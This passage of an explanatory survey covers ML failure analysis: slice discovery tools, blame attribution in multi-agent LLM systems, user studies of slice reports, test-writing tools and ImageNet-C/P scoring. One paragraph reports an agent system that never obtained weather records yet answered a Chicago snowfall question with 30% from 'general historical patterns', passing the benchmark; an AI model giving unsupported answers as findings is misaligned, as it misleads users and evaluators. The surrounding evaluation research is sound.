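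The clusters are also small, averaging 33 images. The tests used five-fold cross-validation, in which a tree learns from four-fifths of the images and predicts the rest, so a typical tree learned from about 27 images. In a cluster of average size, a lead of 18 points amounts to six images.

Rules about components depended less on the cluster. With crowd data, a single component tree for all images scored 71.1% and the separate trees scored 74.7%. However, one input to these trees is whether workers chose the system's caption as one of the best in the top ten, which is almost the same question as whether the caption is satisfactory. The component view built from the system's own confidence scores doesn't have this problem. Its separate trees scored 78.0%, and its single tree scored 67.8%, about ten points better than always predicting "satisfactory". One rule in that single tree is that captions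 are more likely to fail if the detector had low confidence in their words.

None of this establishes causes. The detector's "kite" may be ruining the captions in the baseball cluster, or the same unusual photos may cause errors in the detector and the language model separately. Finding out would require deleting "kite" from the list and rerunning the rest of the system, as in the study of simulated repairs. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing. After looking at the images, Nushi and colleagues concluded that people prefer a caption that names a more specific activity, such as cooking. That explanation is plausible, but the tree shows only that failed captions and standing people often occur together.

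Microsoft, where Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz worked, later released Error Analysis, a free tool that also trains a decision tree to separate a model's errors from its correct answers. For each branch, the tool shows the error rate and the share of all errors that the branch contains. Developers can use these figures to distinguish a tiny branch where the model gets nearly every case wrong from a large branch that contains most of the errors.

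### Systems of several agents

The captioning system sends each image once through three parts in a fixed order, and each part has a clear job. Systems built from language-model agents are much less orderly. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles exchange messages. Magentic-One, for example, has an orchestrator that plans the work and instructs the other agents, including WebSurfer, which browses the web. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that such systems can fail silently and that an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

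Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step that caused the failure. They usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one at which a correct action would have led to success. The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models of the time identified the right step in fewer than 10% of cases.

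Part of the difficulty was that the logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains complete records of 220 failed runs from three systems. They tested an agent that searches these records for the cause of each failure.

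| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because a system may have only a few agents while a log can run to dozens of steps. The method was also given the correct answer to the original task, which an operator often doesn't have. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

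Newer models haven't solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) had three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, go through logs from the two benchmarks step by step. They identified the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Training a model specifically for this task can help. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that a small model trained on annotated failures beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%.

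### Why blame is harder to assign to agents

Uncertain labels can lower a model's measured accuracy even when its answers are right. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of those 14 cases, compared with 53% of the other 15. The difference is large, although the samples are small.

Nine of the doubtful cases involved more than one attempt at the task. An agent system that gets stuck often makes a new plan and starts again, and each attempt can fail for a different reason. In one run with four attempts, the first tried to reach a web page by scrolling and the second by using a calendar, and no single step explains why both failed.

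Two agents shared the fault in five of the cases (some had more than one problem). The orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step in seven cases.

The answer also depends on the definition of blame. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to the point where the system loses its last chance to recover. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they blame the second. Under that rule, the reranker would probably be responsible for the caption with the blender, because it had the last chance to reject the word. Someone looking for the earliest mistake would blame the detector. Annotators disagree even when they share a definition. In TraceElephant, their initial agreement on which step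 to blame was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts this ambiguity and builds a benchmark that records several perspectives on each failure, with the annotators' reasons.

Planting errors is another way to avoid uncertain labels. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The experimenters know where each error is, but as with planted slices, it may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

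### Testing blame by changing a step

Ma and colleagues treat each suspected cause of a failure as a hypothesis and test it, much as the captioning study tested repairs. Their method, DoVer, changes the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions at the suspected step, keeps everything before that step, and lets the system continue from there. It turned 18% of failed runs into successes on tasks from one benchmark and 28% on another. The tests confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the others undecided. In some runs, several changes each led to success, so a successful repair doesn't show that the changed step was the only cause.

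An agent may also succeed after a repair by chance, because its output and the websites it uses vary from run to run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs and repeated each one three times without changing the system. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. One success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

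They also collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems and compared several ways of repairing them.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again with feedback from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Change a step that shows symptoms of failure | 1 | 20.2% |

For the last two methods, the system replayed the recorded run up to the chosen step and continued live from there. One attempt at changing a suspicious step repaired nearly three times as many failures as three attempts at starting again. The method also gave the agent advice that matched the symptom, such as pointing out that it was repeating itself. Luan and colleagues tested the choice of step and the advice together, so the gain could come from either.

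Some of the accepted repairs didn't fix the underlying failure. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never obtained the weather records. On a rerun, the system answered 30%, citing general historical patterns, and the benchmark marked this as correct.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. The same objection applies to Pandora's trees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let the system continue. They also want researchers to measure how faithfully the restored system matches the original. They say none of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, reports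 this measurement.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own test shows why that measurement matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored copies of each state. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the script reached the same final result every time, so the test doesn't show how often imperfect copies lead researchers to blame the wrong step.

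## Studies of people who use slice reports

A slice discovery method returns a group of cases, and a person still has to work out what the cases have in common. Suppose a developer concludes from such a group that a self-driving car's detector misses stop signs in snow. The company may then send cars out to film snowy roads, or delay the car's release in cold regions. If the detector works just as well in snow, the company has wasted this effort, and retraining on the new footage could make the detector worse elsewhere.

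Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people reach the right conclusion. Their model was a standard classifier that named the objects in everyday photos. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used only photos that contained the object, so every error was a missed object. They did not plant any errors. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices. The baseline was four random samples of the model's errors, similar to what a developer would see when browsing errors in no particular order.

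The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. A slice appeared as a page of up to 20 photos, with the model's errors outlined in red. For each slice, participants described one group on which the model seemed to do badly, marked the photos that fit the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people described each of the 60 slices, which produced 180 hypotheses.

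To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photos of the object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing the source of the slice or whether the model was right. They used a written guide to decide doubtful cases. For instance, a photo matched "people feeding a giraffe" only if it showed a person and either the person or the giraffe had food. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photos closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of a giraffe". They left out 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each.

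| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, but only Domino's slices led to significantly more correct hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses that participants formed from PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

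### Photos that match but mislead

PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's, which suggests that coherence is a poor guide to correctness. Across both tools, the number of photos that fitted a hypothesis's description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools. With about 85 hypotheses, the study can rule out a strong correlation but not a modest one of up to roughly 0.3.

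*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a coherent slice can mislead. One automatic caption for a Domino slice clearly described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but the model failed on only 10% of further photos that matched it. The slice may have gathered the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people.

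People also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices. For one slice, everyone wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". But if a slice contained dark photos of giraffes next to zebras, one person might attribute the model's failures to the low light and another to the zebras, and their teams would then collect different photos.

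Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. In an early trial, participants could write whatever they liked, and some combined two groups, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one group per slice, so people who noticed the same two groups may have described different ones.

### How much the small sample can show

The small number of slices is a bigger limitation than having only 15 participants. Domino's 73% comes from 20 slices, five objects and one model, so a few unusually clear slices could have raised it considerably. The significance test compared individual hypotheses, which aren't independent because each person wrote 12 of them and three people described each slice. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the test suggests. Experts might also interpret slices in their own field differently from students looking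 at everyday photos.

The percentages also depend heavily on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. They tried two other ways of finding or comparing photos, and the overall share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the ranking is more believable than any single percentage, at least for this model.

Domino did much worse when software wrote the descriptions. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of Domino's automatic captions on a stronger classifier. In one version, 62% of the captions were nonsensical or left out the object, and in the other, 33% were. For the remaining captions, they labelled up to 50 new photos per caption and found average failure rates of 7% to 9%, lower than the classifier's 11.5% on the original validation photos. Human descriptions may explain why Domino did better in the study by Johnson and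 colleagues, but the model in that study was also weaker, so Domino had more errors to group.

Gao and colleagues built AdaVision so that people could test descriptions as they wrote them. A user describes a group, and the tool retrieves matching photos from a collection of five billion. The user marks the model's errors, and the tool looks for similar photos. Forty participants, working in rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, found nearly twice as many failures this way as with a plain text search. The AdaVision groups that were compared with Domino's had an average failure rate of 28%. AdaVision had an advantage in that comparison because it could search billions of photos while Domino had only a validation set, but the result still shows the value of seeing new examples before settling on a description.

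### Failure reports from crowd workers

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to explain individual errors and left developers to find the patterns. Their main model detected whether a person in a portrait was wearing glasses, with an accuracy above 99%. Each worker received $1 to look at three misclassified portraits and write why the model might have failed on each, which produced 163 reports. Workers wrote another 55 reports describing errors in a second model's photo captions.

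Deblinder, the tool built for this study, extracts common phrases from the reports and places related phrases near each other on a map. A developer reads the reports behind a phrase and groups them under a hypothesis. To test it, the developer can run the model on new photos that fit the hypothesis or edit an existing photo, for example by darkening a pair of clear frames to see if the model then detects the glasses.

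Ten practitioners, eight of them PhD candidates, used Deblinder on the glasses reports in sessions of up to an hour.

| Hypothesis | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Covered eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

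This agreement shows that the reports contained recognisable themes, but the themes could still be wrong, because everyone read the same reports. Some indirect evidence supports the most common ones. Cabrera and colleagues retrained the model with 673 extra photos, mostly of people with clear glasses or covered faces. At almost every training size, this improved the model more than adding 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses. The other hypotheses weren't tested this way.

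Cabrera and colleagues didn't run a slice discovery algorithm on the same model, so the comparison with algorithms is argued rather than tested. An algorithm could find thin rims only if the columns or embedding it searched captured them, while a crowd worker can write "thin rims". The caption reports likewise showed that the model often mentioned a nonexistent frisbee when captioning images of standing dogs. Unlike the crowd workers who labelled data for Pandora, Deblinder's workers could name any cause they thought of. In a released product, users could also report failures on inputs that the test set lacks.

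Algorithms have the advantage of using correct predictions as well as errors. If thin rims are just as common among the portraits the model gets right, an algorithm that compares error rates won't flag them, but a collection of failure reports still might. It is easy to overlook that the reports cover only errors, and one participant didn't realise at first that they all described misclassified images. Reports also depend on people recognising mistakes, which is much easier with portraits than with financial data.

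### Tools for writing tests

Testers of language software can write new examples instead of waiting for a failure to appear in a dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a tool that gives testers a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. For each ability, a tester can write simple examples with known answers, change an input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, or change it in ways that should shift the answer in a known direction. Testers can use templates to turn one idea into many examples. "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the object, and a language model suggests words to fill them.

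Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without help, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the templates. The table shows averages per person. A fault is a failed test that the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
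| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. The templates produced about 40 times as many examples per test but only 0.7 more faults on average, a small difference for groups of six. Participants rated the faults they had found, but someone who hadn't written any tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. In a separate session of about five hours, the team behind a commercial Microsoft model for detecting positive and negative opinions ran about 20 tests. They found many faults they hadn't known about, although the model had already been tested extensively.

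AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gives more of the work to a language model. GPT-3 writes new tests similar to a few existing ones, and the tool runs them and shows the user the likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests and sorts them into topics, and the next round builds on those.

Ten experts each completed eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a moderation model would flag as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes with a tool that showed the model's predictions as they typed, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found failures about ten times as fast with AdaTest, but they always used it second, so practice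 may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

Six more participants judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements. They were about twice as likely to accept statements from testers who shared their political views as statements from testers who were only pretending to. A company that wants to know how its model treats a group of people should therefore ask members of that group to test it.

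Like UUB, AdaTest steers its search towards failures, so the number of failures it finds doesn't show how often the model fails on a topic. CheckList's earlier tests of the same Microsoft model had found failure rates of 4% on a set that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated positive ones. AdaTest users still found many failures on both topics. For example, the model labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. These failures are worth fixing even if they are rare.

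### Language models as judges

By 2026, language models were also judging whether a test was fair and whether a reported failure was real. *AdaT²* (2026), which tests conversational agents, compares the judgements of GPT-6.1 Sol with those of one human expert on airline tasks. They agreed on the validity of 85% of 60 tests. They also agreed on the outcome of 99.4% of test runs, but the agent had passed nearly all of them. The expert agreed with the model on five of the seven reported failures, called one a false alarm and did not confirm the other. Two other language models made the same two mistakes, so a vote among the three wouldn't have corrected either. Seven failures are too few to estimate an error rate. The comparison also covers only individual tests, so it can't show whether a language model would describe a failing slice more reliably than the students did.

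### Checking a hypothesis about a slice

To check a slice description properly, a developer needs new examples that fit it and similar examples that don't. For example, to test whether the glasses detector misses thin frames, a developer could collect 100 new portraits of people in thin frames and 100 of people in thick frames from the same source. If the detector misses 25 of the thin frames and 5 of the thick ones, the results support the hypothesis. If it misses 25 of each, the cause is probably that the new portraits are harder in general, rather than the thin frames.

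The examples are fresh only if they played no part in suggesting the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues left out photos that AdaVision users had already seen. Johnson and colleagues drew their examples from the test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis may also have been counted as evidence for it.

Both sets should also come from the same kind of search. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photos that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos, probably because CLIP favours clear, typical views. If the model recognised broccoli in 60% of the photos CLIP found for "broccoli on pizza", that would be 28 points worse than on the photos from the plain search, but 2 points better than on all broccoli photos.

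Comparing a large group with the overall average can hide a problem, because the group's own results pull the average down. If half the photos fit a description and the model gets 60% of them right and 90% of the rest, its average is 75%. The group is only 15 points below that average but 30 points below the other photos. A gap measured on few photos is also uncertain. A measured gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 25 points with 15 matching photos, the minimum that Johnson and colleagues accepted, and about 16 points with 40.

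The comparison is most informative when the examples differ in only one respect. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the male and female names, so that the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. A developer who tried only the first version would probably have concluded that the model couldn't handle the word "not".

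## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are built and scored

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compares image classifiers' answers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos with their answers on degraded copies of the same photos, which isolates the effect of the degradation.

The paper contains two benchmarks. ImageNet-C measures accuracy on visibly degraded photos, and ImageNet-P measures whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when a photo changes very slightly.

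### Average case and worst case

Most research on robust image classifiers at the time concerned adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure robustness to damage that nobody chose. If *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *c* a corruption, then:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions *c* of P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)

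This average is meant to weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

adversarial robustness = minimum over changes δ smaller than *b* of P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*)

Here δ is a change to the pixel values and *b* is a small limit on its size. Suppose a classifier recognises the dog in 99 of 100 altered copies of a photo. Its average-case result is 99%, but its worst-case result is a failure, because an attacker would choose the copy it gets wrong. The operator of a traffic camera mostly needs good average-case results, since fog isn't designed to fool the classifier. The operator of a filter for banned images also needs good worst-case results, because some users will search for a copy that gets through.

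### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Poor light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a small image, saving it in a smaller file |

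Each corruption has five levels, from barely visible to severe, which gives 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images. The software varies the damage where it can, so no two photos have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so the conditions overlap slightly. For example, a photo in the noise test also has slight compression damage.

The benchmark is meant to test whether classifiers can handle kinds of damage they have never seen, as people do well with a new photo filter. Training on the 15 corruptions would defeat that purpose, and a good score afterward could be misleading, because earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur doesn't necessarily handle other types. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), banned training on any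 of the 75 conditions. The 2019 version discourages this and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers may use other training data and other distortions.

The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for researchers to tune their methods on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some later studies, including *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), test on all 19 corruptions, so their averages aren't comparable with the standard score.

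### Corruption error and relative corruption error

To score a classifier, researchers measure its error rate on the clean photos and then at each severity of each corruption. They compare the results with those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is:

CE = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities

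ImageNet-C divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of photos with impulse noise but only 56.5% with brightness changes. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 resulting corruption errors, expressed as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

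The second score measures how far a classifier declines from its own performance on clean photos:

relative CE = sum of the model's (error rate − clean error rate) / sum of AlexNet's (error rate − clean error rate)

Both sums again run over the five severities, and the relative mCE averages the result over the 15 corruptions. The error rates below are invented, except the baseline's clean error, which is AlexNet's.

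| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |
| Model B | 35% | 38% | 46% | 54% | 62% | 70% | 270 |
| Baseline | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

Model A has a corruption error of 250/395, or 63%. The relative score subtracts five times each model's clean error from its total, which leaves 250 − 120 = 130 for Model A and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5 for the baseline. Model A's relative corruption error is therefore 130/177.5, or 73%. Model B has a higher corruption error, 68%, but a much lower relative corruption error, 95/177.5, or 54%.

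The two scores rank the models differently because Model B has a higher error rate on clean photos, and corruption raises it by less. An operator should choose Model A, which makes fewer errors at four severities and the same number at the fifth. The relative score indicates how much a clean test overstates a model's accuracy in bad conditions, but it's a poor guide to quality by itself. For example, a classifier that guessed at random would do equally badly on clean and corrupted photos, so its relative corruption error would be about zero.

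### Small changes from frame to frame

ImageNet-P measures stability. For each validation photo and each of ten perturbations, Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame is the previous one with a slight change, such as a one-pixel shift sideways, a small rotation or a little more brightness. For the two noise perturbations, every frame is the clean photo with a small amount of fresh noise.

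The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes:

flip probability = number of changed answers / (*m* × (*n* − 1))

Here *m* is the number of sequences and *n* is the number of frames in each. 100 sequences of 31 frames contain 3,000 steps, so 150 changed answers would give a flip probability of 5%. For noise, each noisy frame is compared with the clean photo. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average flip rate over the ten perturbations.

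The ResNet-18 network had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences where the object slowly changes size. In a sequence of 31 frames, its prediction would change nearly five times on average, although neighbouring frames look almost the same.

Some products show users the five most likely answers, so the paper also measures how much that list changes. The top-5 distance adds up how many places each of the first five answers moves, ignoring any movement after an answer leaves the list. Swapping the first two answers gives a distance of 2, and dropping the fifth while the others stay in place gives 1. Reversing the whole list gives 12. ResNet-18 averaged 3.6 per step on the size sequences.

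Neither measure uses the correct labels, so a team could run the same test on its own photos without labelling them. But the scores make sense only alongside accuracy, because a classifier that called every photo a dog would have a perfect flip probability of zero.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested large general-purpose vision models for a similar kind of stability. It measured how far edits such as compression and contrast adjustment move an image's embedding. The six models, from OpenAI and Meta, were generally not robust to the nine kinds of edit tested. The edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings, although an embedding can move without changing the final answer.

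### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that other researchers had developed between 2012 and the late 2010s, all trained on clean ImageNet photos.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
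| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

The mCE fell from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted photos came from better overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

This conclusion holds even without dividing by AlexNet's errors. In the paper's figures, AlexNet's error rate rises 35 percentage points, from 43.5% on clean photos to about 79% on corrupted ones, while ResNet-50's rises 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. But the conclusion depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 loses roughly half under corruption and AlexNet loses more than 60%, so ResNet-50 is more robust by this measure.

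Hendrycks and Dietterich also called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman". They based this on earlier studies that had compared people and networks on noisy or blurred images, and didn't test people on ImageNet-C.

Stability and accuracy under corruption are partly separate properties. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better flip rate.

### Methods that helped

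The paper also tested ways to improve on ResNet-50.

| Network or method | Clean error | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with contrast equalisation | 23.6% | 74.5 |
| MSDNet (multiscale) | 24.6% | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 |
| Multigrid network (multiscale) | 24.6% | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained partly on stylised photos | | 69.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 |
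| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 |

Contrast equalisation evens out the contrast in each part of a photo before classification. Multiscale networks process coarse and fine versions of the image in parallel, which helped especially against noise. Stylised photos are training images repainted in other artistic styles so that the network relies less on surface texture. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later designs that combine more of a network's intermediate features.

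DenseNet-121's result is the most informative because the model makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photos but has a lower mCE, so better general accuracy can't explain it. Its relative mCE was 92.8, compared with 105.0 for ResNet-50 and 80.1 for the much larger ResNeXt-101. Larger versions of both designs did better than smaller ones on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

Attackers had already learned to bypass one defence against adversarial examples, but it still produced one of the largest gains in stability, reducing flips by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images.

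Several plausible methods failed to improve robustness. Removing noise from photos before classifying them raised the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also blurred fine detail in photos that had no noise. A team that tested only on noisy photos might have released this change as an improvement. Training a network to give the same answer for noisy and clean copies also raised the mCE, at every setting tried. Smaller networks were less robust, though simpler models might be expected to generalise better. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each photo improved accuracy but didn't noticeably improve robustness beyond that gain in accuracy.

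### Later versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich released smaller versions, such as CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, for researchers without the resources to run millions of full-size images. CIFAR-10-C and the later CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions to 32-by-32-pixel images. Their results call for caution because Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2018 that robustness on images this small did not predict robustness on larger ones.

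Other researchers applied new corruptions to the same photos. ImageNet-C̄ adds ten types, and ImageNet-3DCC adds twelve that imitate damage in three-dimensional scenes, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes. These versions help show whether a method works only on the original 15 corruptions. Accuracy can also vary widely among the new corruptions. In *Later Is Better* (2026), one version of a small classifier correctly classified 66% of photos with "brownish noise" and 19% of photos with "inverted sparkles", both at severity 5.

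For object detection, COCO-C applies the corruptions to a standard set of images of everyday scenes, and Cityscapes-C does the same for street scenes photographed from a car. Earlier datasets contained damaged images of traffic signs. Speech researchers had already been testing recognisers on recordings with added background noise since at least 2000, when the Aurora test set appeared. They paid more attention to street noise and chatter than to deliberate attacks.

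### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The lowest mCE published in this period appears to be 19.6, reported in *DINOv3* (2025). The DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from images without captions or labels. To test it, its developers left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's labelled training photos. They tested other large models in the same way.

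| Model | Main training data | Clean error | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion selected Instagram images, plus ImageNet and other collections | 11.6% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Over 40 billion image-text pairs | 10.7% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | A selected set of web images | 12.7% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Over 40 billion image-text pairs | 10.9% | 30.0 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 is relative to AlexNet's error. AlexNet gets about 79% of the corrupted photos wrong on average, so DINOv3 gets roughly 15 or 16% wrong. That is about four points above its error on clean photos, compared with a 37-point rise for ResNet-50. The finding that robustness had not improved since AlexNet no longer holds for the best models. Clean accuracy still doesn't determine mCE, since SigLIP 2 makes slightly fewer errors than DINOv3 on clean photos but has a much higher mCE.

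Models trained without such large collections score considerably worse. An archived leaderboard, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, lists 31.4 as the best result without extra training data, from 2022. The leaderboard relied on submissions, so it may have missed better results. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a new network with 57 million parameters, less than a hundredth of DINOv3's size, and 42.6 for an older network, CAFormer-B36. The leaderboard lists 30.8 for a version of CAFormer-B36 with extra training data and a higher input resolution. This 12-point difference suggests that training data and resolution can matter more than the network's design.

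Small differences in how the test is run can change a score by several points. The leaderboard lists an mCE of 28.2 for DINOv2, while the DINOv3 paper reports 24.1 for the same model. The paper's evaluation used enlarged test images, which may explain the difference. This 4.1-point gap is larger than DINOv3's 3.1-point lead over PEcore, so comparing scores from separate papers could easily have ranked DINOv3 and PEcore in the wrong order.

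Training on billions of web images also changes what the benchmark measures. A collection of 1.7 billion Instagram pictures almost certainly includes many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. The rules allow this because the model wasn't trained on ImageNet-C's own corruptions. But a low score then shows that the model handles these kinds of damage, and is much weaker evidence that it would handle kinds absent from its training data.

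### Choices inside the score

The definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur, but the mCE gives all 15 the same weight. Frosted-glass blur therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which is far more common. The three types of noise make up a fifth of the score, and networks tend to perform similarly on all three.

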